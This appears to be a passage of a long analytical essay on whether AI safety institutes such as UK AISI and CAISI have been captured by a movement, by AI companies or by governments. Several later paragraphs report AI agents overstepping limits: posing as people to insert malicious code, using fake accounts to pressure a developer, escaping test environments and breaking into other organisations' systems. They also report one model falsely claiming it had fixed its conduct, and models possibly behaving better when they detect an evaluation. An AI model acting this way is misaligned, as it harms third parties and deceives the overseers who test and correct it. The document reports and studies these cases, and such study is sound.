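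The same announcement introduced four other leaders. Mara Campbell had managed operations at another Commerce agency, and Adam Russell was an anthropologist who had run research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political scientist from Stanford, would bring in the views of civil society groups. Mark Latonero specialised in the social effects of technology and had worked on NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Elizabeth Kelly was already director and Elham Tabassi was chief technology officer. Christiano's post had the most influence over testing, but the leadership was not drawn from one movement.

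The claim that he diverted the institute is also weakened by the executive order, which had assigned the work on weapons before he arrived. To support the claim, someone would have to show that he chose different tests than another qualified person would have, and no public evidence allows that comparison.

### Byline Times and the UK taskforce

In 2023, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* made similar accusations about the forerunner of UK AISI. The journalism nonprofit The Citizens had looked into four people:

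- Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. His Alignment Research Center was also one of the taskforce's partners.
- Krueger, one of the first research leads, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies and had helped to get a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, a research institute in Montreal.
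- Yoshua Bengio, also on the board, led Mila, which had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016.
- Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.

The official announcements confirm that all four held roles at the taskforce but don't mention the grants or the shared home. The evidence for those comes from the article itself. Two of the four cases concern ties to Google or DeepMind more than to effective altruism. The article says Krueger "personally received" his $2.3 million, but if these were research grants, as is likely for an academic, most of the money would have paid for students and equipment.

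Three of the board's seven members were national security officials, so the board as a whole gives a different impression from the four profiles. Politico's claim that year that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's work on advanced AI fits the board poorly. It may fit the technical side better, since Christiano's organisation was a partner and Krueger helped to plan the research. But Krueger left within months, and he is hardly a loyal insider, since he used LessWrong in 2023 to criticise safety researchers outside academia for their reluctance to publish in ordinary scientific venues.

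The article quotes the taskforce's first progress report, which said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. DSIT did not answer when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. DSIT's failure to answer is a better reason for concern than anyone's philosophical beliefs, because the public could not tell how the taskforce had handled conflicts of interest.

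### Whether other experts would have chosen the same agenda

The taskforce's early subjects included biosecurity and cybersecurity, which an intelligence agency with no interest in effective altruism would probably have picked too. Deceptive behaviour, along with the wider worry about loss of human control, is the topic the movement did most to put on the agenda.

Other researchers do not seem to find that agenda eccentric, since respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey mostly agreed across disciplines about how serious the risks were. The movement also does not have a single view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety researchers, found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect.

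The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers often talk as though the field were about catastrophes from future systems. They argue for a simpler definition, on which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On their definition, an AI safety institute could not justify leaving out bias just by claiming that bias is not really safety.

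The movement's methods may also have spread its priorities. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the safety community's success partly to numerical tests, which policymakers tend to prefer, and to practical proposals that fit existing rules, and gives UK AISI's evaluations as an example. This would favour risks that a benchmark can measure over harms that take months of fieldwork to understand. But a preference for numerical tests cannot explain the neglect of bias, because researchers have had such tests for bias for years.

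### Near-term harms

Critics of the movement expected it to crowd out attention to harms that people already suffer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might give AI one burst of attention and then move on. If so, hearings on extinction would displace hearings on discrimination. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss both.

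The removal of bias as a topic from UK AISI's agenda only weakly supports the critics' prediction, because bias was still a priority in November 2023, when the movement's influence should have been near its peak. The government's turn towards security in 2025 fits the timing better.

An institute is also only one part of a government. British law already covered the misuse of personal data, and the Information Commissioner had ruled that the data sharing behind a DeepMind health app broke it. No regulator was testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. That gap is a fair argument for giving the job to a new institute, provided the older regulators have enough money and expertise for theirs. To prove displacement, a critic would have to show that those regulators lost staff or attention because of the institute, and none of the critics here provides such evidence.

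### Evidence of dangerous capabilities

In 2023, Venkatasubramanian called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". That claim is now much harder to defend, at least for misuse, because UK AISI's red team has obtained anthrax instructions from a chatbot.

Ahmed's own objection is more precise. She told Hendrix that instructions for making biological weapons have been online for as long as the internet has existed, and that an attacker would still need the physical means to make one. A chatbot that produces a recipe therefore does not necessarily make an attack more likely. Uplift studies are meant to measure how much difference the chatbot makes. If they kept finding no effect and the biology team kept its budget anyway, the charge of capture would be much stronger.

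Loss of control is harder to settle, because most of the evidence comes from experiments in artificial settings. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", the idea that an AI system might secretly pursue its own aims. The paper compares this research to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. It notes that most claims about scheming come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expect very powerful AI soon, and it warns of groupthink.

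Chris Summerfield, one of UK AISI's research directors, was the lead author of the paper, which he wrote with colleagues at the institute. A body that the movement had fully captured would be unlikely to publish that criticism under a research director's name. Summerfield and his colleagues wanted the institute to keep working on the subject, and they wanted better experiments, with proper control conditions and less reliance on striking anecdotes.

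## Dependence on AI companies for access, information and careers

Summerfield and his colleagues could ask for better experiments on scheming because UK AISI has access to advanced models. The companies that build those models decide which ones the institute gets, how early and in what form. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that some analysts thought the institutes' closeness to industry was productive but might affect their impartiality.

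The worry can be set out in four steps:

1. The institute needs a model before its release, while the developer can still change it.
2. The company shares the model voluntarily and can stop doing so.
3. The institute therefore takes care of the relationship.
4. Publishing an embarrassing result, or complaining in public about poor access, might now cost the institute the next model.

An institute that depends on a company for access may withhold results that would damage the company, even if the company never threatens it. Suppose that publishing such a result would do an amount of good B but raise the probability of losing future access by p, and that this access is worth V. An institute that weighs nothing else will publish only if B is greater than p × V. The institute has to guess p, so a nervous director may hold back a result that a calmer one would publish.

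An institute may well serve the public better by keeping one report private so that it can test the next ten models. But V should then measure only how access benefits the public, and an institute can easily include the benefit to its own prestige.

Companies also benefit from sharing their models with the institutes, because skilled attackers test their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express reprinted, that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". A lab that stopped sharing models after a critical report would lose that help and look as if it had something to hide. This should keep p fairly low, at least for a lab that cares about its reputation for safety.

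### The negotiations of 2023

The UK government and AI companies began bargaining over access to models before the institute existed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, and each agreed to let his government test models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access", a phrase the two sides had negotiated without agreeing on the technical details. A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what it meant.

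The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Officials could have used them to run a model on their own secure computers and examine its internal workings. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them against theft, and sharing them with one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

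TIME treats this as an early sign that the labs held the power, since officials decided that keeping them friendly mattered more than pressing them. A milder interpretation is that a chat interface was enough for the tests of 2023, so the government gave up something it did not need. But officials would have had a motive to conclude that they didn't need it after learning that they couldn't get it.

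The tests would run on the companies' computers, and some researchers worried that a company able to watch them could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. Testers would not type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

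The logging agreement was a real concession that protects the tests from the company with the most interest in the result, although the institute presumably has to trust the companies to honor it.

Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, acknowledged the incentive to TIME. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he said, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He did not say that the institute had softened any finding. He also thought that, with the access the institute then had, some experiments could be done only inside the labs. He said the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

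The institutes' relationships with AI companies now involve more than testing. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it is deepening its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research agreement. A dispute over a test of a DeepMind model could therefore also put joint research at risk.

### Information and careers

A tester who can send prompts to a model still depends on the company to explain how it trained the model and which safeguards were switched on. Companies can choose to offer much more, as OpenAI did in late 2026 when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each needs, OpenAI will give them source code, training data, conversations with its engineers and model checkpoints, which are versions saved during training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

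OpenAI picked all four, and none is a government body. Their deep access should help them find faults that nobody could find through a chat window, but it also brings them closer to the people they assess. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish.

Career prospects create another kind of dependence. Staff who may want to work at a lab have a personal reason not to make enemies there, but the effect probably differs between roles. A red-teamer advertises their skill by breaking a famous company's safeguards, so career hopes may make them try harder. A policy official has more to gain from being known as someone the labs can deal with, and is also more likely to write the summary that reaches a minister. Studies of where staff at other regulators later work bear on this question, but nobody has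 published one on an AI institute.

Past jobs at AI companies can constrain institute staff as much as the prospect of future ones. Former employees of AI companies told a House of Commons committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Some of those restrictions may still bind a person who moves to an institute. An engineer could then know about a weakness in a former employer's model but not be free to tell colleagues where to look.

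### The refusals of September 2026

UK AISI's access looked secure in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

In June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A member of the House of Lords said the company had been given less than 90 minutes to comply (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, the American authorities acted after discovering a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic took its most advanced models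 off the world market for several weeks. This probably made labs more nervous about testers in general, because a jailbreak could now lose a company weeks of foreign sales rather than just embarrass it.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials were alarmed and feared this was the start of a trend. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

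OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the institute access to GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete mentioned this in the same letter, and the Cabinet Office mentioned it when ITPro asked about the refusal.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg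 (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day Narayan said that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government (Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026)).

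The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The actual interruption could have been longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico reported it. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between the launch and the news of the reversal, and it is unclear whether the institute received that model afterwards.

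### Company choice or government instruction

| Model | What happened | Who seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic gave it only to US organisations | Anthropic, perhaps at the US government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI tested it before release | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House asked the companies to wait | The US government, if the companies complied |

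The reports disagree about why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. In October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* both stated that the White House's move led Anthropic to withhold it. In September, the Financial Times' source had said only that some British officials suspected an American request, which nobody had confirmed. The later reports may rest on new information or may have merged two events from the same month.

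Some evidence does point to the government. Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, and the American official described a policy that covered every new model. OpenAI's decision to share Astra at about the same time is harder to explain. It is consistent with that policy if American agencies had already finished with Astra, because the White House was asking companies only to delay access. Otherwise, OpenAI either never received such a request or ignored it.

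Retaliation is an unlikely explanation for UK AISI not getting Mythos 5.1. The institute had published an unflattering report about Mythos 5 in August, a few weeks earlier, but Anthropic left out every organisation outside the United States, whether or not it had criticised the company.

If the White House was behind both episodes, milder findings would not have protected the institute's access. Staff might conclude that tact helps them less than they thought. They might also become more anxious to please the companies, because a company that values the institute could argue for it in Washington.

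The refusals also had different practical effects. Once a company puts a model on general sale, the institute can presumably use it as a customer, but only with the public safeguards in place and too late to warn the developer before release. Mythos 5.1 was never on general sale, so the institute could not test it even as a customer.

### Identity, status and relationships

Companies can influence an institute without controlling its access. The law professor James Kwak set out the idea of cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. He asked why American financial regulators had come to see so much from the banks' point of view before the 2008 crisis, and described three influences on them.

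Identity leads regulators to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group. A former DeepMind engineer at an institute may still feel more like an AI researcher than a public official, and the kind of "lab blinders" Irving described can remain after the engineer leaves the company.

**Status** makes people defer to those they regard as more successful or more intelligent. AI companies employ some of the field's most admired researchers and pay them many times what an institute can.

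It is harder to reject the view of someone you know and will meet again. Testers and lab engineers work on the same faults and go to the same conferences, and some used to share an office.

These influences should be strongest when a technical question is hard and honest people could answer it either way, as is the case in much of an AI institute's work. Cultural capture could affect whether a tester calls a 15-point rise in novices' success "significant", but it isn't needed to explain why they accept that a program crashed.

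Kwak's theory is hard to test because a regulator who agrees with industry out of friendship looks the same as one persuaded by good arguments. Evidence from inside an organisation helps, and a report on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provides some.

### The Beim report

The New York Fed supervised several of the largest American banks but had failed to see how much danger they were in. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim interviewed people at the New York Fed and wrote a confidential report. It became widely known only in 2014, when ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on it.

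Beim found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less firmly. One employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and many rounds of discussion in search of consensus weakened their findings.

This last problem can arise without any sympathy for banks, because an organisation that dislikes internal conflict will tend to drop its sharpest findings. The industry then benefits even if it has done nothing. Under the definition used here, this would count as capture only if the banks' own actions had helped to cause it.

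The New York Fed could legally demand information from banks, a power UK AISI lacks, and still treated them gently, so statutory access powers might not be enough to make an AI institute bold. But the Fed's teams worked with the same banks for long periods, while a model test may take only days or weeks. Beim also relied on people looking back after a disaster, when it was easier to see which warnings had mattered.

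### Signs to look for in an AI institute

| Influence | Possible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Testers dismiss outside critics as people who do not understand the technology | Some critics do misunderstand it |
| Status | A famous lab scientist gets a report changed, and an unknown academic with the same objection does not | The scientist knows the model better |
| Relationships | Labs with many former employees at the institute get more time before publication | Their faults take longer to fix |
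| Fear of conflict | Findings become milder at each internal review | Reviewers correct exaggerations |

A single case of any of these would prove little. Repeated cases would be more convincing, especially if the changes nearly always helped a company, but outsiders would need the internal drafts to see the pattern.

An institute's public language is easier to check, but it is weaker evidence. In his letter to Parliament, de Zoete credited "trusted relationships" with making the institute's tests possible, which is friendly to companies but also accurately describes a voluntary system. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) goes further and describes CAISI as having "assisted American AI developers". That phrase reflects CAISI's mandate, because President Trump had given it the task of working with American developers to protect the private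 sector. A critic might think it sounds more like a service for companies than a check on them, but it does not necessarily show that the staff favour companies.

### Interviews with AI policy experts

Kevin Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy more broadly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence:

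| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too much.

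With only seventeen experts, the order of the table means little. The counts also measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Lobbying of Congress is easier to observe than an official's admiration for a lab scientist, and this alone could explain why more experts mentioned advocacy than status.

The study was about American policymaking and did not measure capture at any AI safety institute, where its channels would probably rank differently. An institute that writes no regulations is a less obvious target for lobbying, but it depends on companies for information more than most agencies do. Agenda-setting could also happen without anyone telling the institute what to study. If a lab readily shares a model for hacking tests but makes research on the model's internal workings difficult, the institute will learn more about hacking.

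### Findings that companies might have preferred to keep private

Despite this dependence, a substantial amount of bad news about the companies has become public. The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In an earlier test of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. In 2025, both institutes also found security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies then publicly described the improvements they had made.

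Some alarming findings are less unwelcome to a company than they seem. In December 2026 UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to resist attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)). This is worrying for anyone who runs a network, but it also shows that OpenAI's newest product is very good at a difficult job.

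The institute handled that result carefully. It disclosed that OpenAI's safeguards were off, that the network had no human defenders, and that an error in its own router had given the models a better starting position than intended. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and plans to test other companies' models on the same network (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). These caveats suggest both ways the result may mislead, by overstating the models' abilities or understating them, as one would expect from testers trying to get the answer right.

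Findings about safeguards and behaviour are a better test of independence, because they rarely make a product look good. The August 2026 report described AI agents that did things nobody had authorised. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, an opinion article, says that models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed as people to try to insert malicious code into real software. When asked about its conduct, one model called it a mistake and falsely claimed to have fixed it. In one case Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

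The institute named models from two companies whose cooperation it needed. It also embarrassed itself, since its own evaluation had exposed an uninvolved outsider to a model. Anthropic had already suffered some of the damage, having recently admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so the institute had less to lose by publishing the report than it would have had a few months earlier.

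A later disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic is probably the best evidence of the institute's independence. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was improved training, which would reflect well on Anthropic. The other was that newer models could tell when they were being evaluated, and so might behave worse in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum reported the dispute about two weeks after the White House's reversal, when the institute had good reason to avoid an argument with Anthropic.

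These cases span several companies and years, and they rule out the simplest version of capture, in which an institute keeps quiet about anything that would upset a lab. A subtler bias could still affect which results the institute publishes and how strongly it words them.

### What outsiders cannot judge

UK AISI often does not publish its results, citing security and intellectual property. Suppose two institutes each test ten models and publish three critical reports. At the first, the other seven models passed every test. The second withheld seven results that were worse than the three it published. Their public records would be identical, and both could truthfully say they publish criticism of AI companies.

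Secrecy sometimes covers results that favor the company. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, which had not previously been reported. Two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known. Google would presumably have welcomed publicity for that result, so a general habit of confidentiality explains the silence better than a wish to protect the company.

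The government sometimes discloses which models the institute has tested and sometimes refuses to. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell Parliament whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested Mythos and Fable early, and in September officials volunteered that it had tested GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have agreed to those disclosures, but if the government mainly reports the cases where the institute got access, outsiders will overestimate how much access it gets.

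A yearly count would reduce this uncertainty without revealing dangerous details. For each company, it could list how many models the institute requested, how many it received before release, how many serious weaknesses it found, and how many of those it later confirmed were fixed. The last figure may be the most useful, because the institute often doesn't disclose whether companies acted on its findings.

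## Control by the government of the day

Ministers could order such a count, and they could also forbid it. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a statute of its own. Parliament and Congress did not have to vote to create them, so a government does not need a vote to change what they do. It can redirect an institute through

- **its name and remit**, by rewriting the list of risks that the institute studies,
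- **appointments**, by choosing the director and replacing one it dislikes,
- **the budget**, by cutting it or by leaving it unchanged while the work grows,
- **permission to publish**, by keeping finished reports inside government, and
- **transfers of work**, by giving a task to a security agency that classifies its results.

The Trump administration appears to have used all of these except a budget cut. CAISI's budget has stayed the same since 2024, although there are now many more models to test.

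### The American change of mission

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* also quotes his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anyone, so at first the change mostly affected the institute's tone and purpose.

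NIST's official page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out the new purpose. The center took that name in autumn 2026 but is still called CAISI below. It is industry's main government contact for testing, and its evaluations should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden back doors in foreign adversaries' systems and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

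In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The first two aim to increase the use of American AI. Testers who share that aim have a reason to dislike bad news about American products, even if nobody tells them to hide it. But foreign buyers may want proof that a competent body has tested what they are buying, which would give CAISI a reason to test honestly.

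Lutnick's directives also affected the agreements under which companies share their models. In 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier agreements that the parties had renegotiated to match the directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The companies were evidently still willing to work with CAISI under its new mission.

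### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic.

According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a vaguer account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Daily Signal article by Mitchell (2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

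These accounts disagree about whether Burns ever held the post. They don't conflict about the reason, because "a different direction" isn't one.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain. Meanwhile, according to a report that Mitchell cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's newest model.

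Burns would have been in charge of testing Anthropic's products soon after leaving the company, which was a reasonable ground for objecting to him. His time at OpenAI raised a similar problem, but MeriTalk's summary of the Post's story mentions only Anthropic. Close ties to the technology industry did not disqualify people in general, since Trump's first AI czar of this term was the investor David Sacks. If the Post was right, the quarrel with Anthropic explains the removal better than any general rule about conflicts of interest. The reported objection to Burns was his former employer, whereas critics of Paul Christiano's appointment two years earlier had objected to his links with a movement.

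The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the resignation, that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The official's explanation could still be true, but it is hard to check because it came only after Fall resigned.

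### The halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI was not among the three, although it already tested models for the same abilities.

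A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but objected that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. He asked the officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

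His argument was mainly about American competitiveness. Both CAISI evaluations he cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and he did not ask for more unfavorable findings about American labs.

The text of the order to stop publishing does not appear to be public. The best evidence of a change is the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), which states that the center had stopped publishing its research. The article dates Congress's questions about this to August, but Budd's letter shows that at least one senator was asking in June.

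The halt was not complete. NIST's page on the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. In October CAISI helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises companies on what to do when an AI agent gets out of control. One of its ten voluntary practices is to share information about incidents with the public.

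Neither document is a test of an American model. In NIST's undated news list, joint work by CAISI and UK AISI appears between the DeepSeek evaluation published in May and the October guidance, so that work may have come before the reported order. The public record therefore fits a ban on results about American models, with an exception for Chinese ones, but it also fits a broader ban that officials later relaxed. CAISI had been publishing evaluations of Chinese models before June, so the GLM-5.2 assessment may just continue that practice.

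Secrecy has a security purpose. A detailed report on which hacking tasks a model can complete would help an attacker choose a model, and it might reveal what American agencies know. These risks justify withholding the details of some tests, but they are a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place or a general statement that the developer's safeguards failed.

### Who runs CAISI

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, is also CAISI's acting director. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). When Fall resigned, the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but it still had none on 8 November.

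Raman may not have the most say over CAISI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, which would be about the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. Budd had addressed his letter to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick, so he apparently already saw them as the people to ask.

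A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials described the arrangement to the Associated Press as a request to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the three officials have changed jobs or only report to someone new. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

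The center's latest name probably comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in laws and certain older documents. The two terms mean the same thing for now, and the order changes no statute. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one is not known to have changed CAISI's work.

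On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief as three other members. None of the four is from NIST or the Commerce Department.

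The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. Nothing public suggests that the Force has taken over CAISI, and the White House became involved in running the center months before the Force existed. The February recommendations could affect CAISI more than anything the Force has done so far.

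On the day of the September order, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, says that they promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are keeping to the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. An auditor hired by a company can see only what the company allows, so government testing could still add something if the government gets better access and reports what it finds.

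### The British change of name

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons committee that oversees science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that his department was handling these through other programmes. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports work on bias and discrimination.

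| Subject | What Kyle decided |
|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | No longer a focus |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Models from any country, open or closed | The institute should take a leading role in testing them |

His two reasons were that the abilities most relevant to national security had grown over the previous 18 months and that the public expected such an institute to deal with serious threats. He cited no survey for the second. He referred to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, on loss of control, and wrote that the government could not safely ignore risks from the models themselves. An institute with a narrow security agenda might have dropped that subject as too speculative.

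Kyle also stressed the institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In response, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the possibility that UK AISI would examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence, where an adversary might extract sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

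Her statement does not mention that bias was dropped as a subject. She worried that a government eager to use AI in defence and companies eager to sell it might both want the same favourable test result. UK AISI's published findings do not support this worry, since its August 2026 report on unauthorised behaviour embarrassed two major labs. However, that report did not assess military use, and any defence assessments would probably be secret.

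The British and American governments also treated security work differently. Kyle kept it inside the institute and brought in defence and intelligence bodies as partners. Trump's June order gave a central part of this work to other agencies, and according to CAISI's official page, CAISI's own evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security are "unclassified".

### Whether political control is a safeguard or a threat

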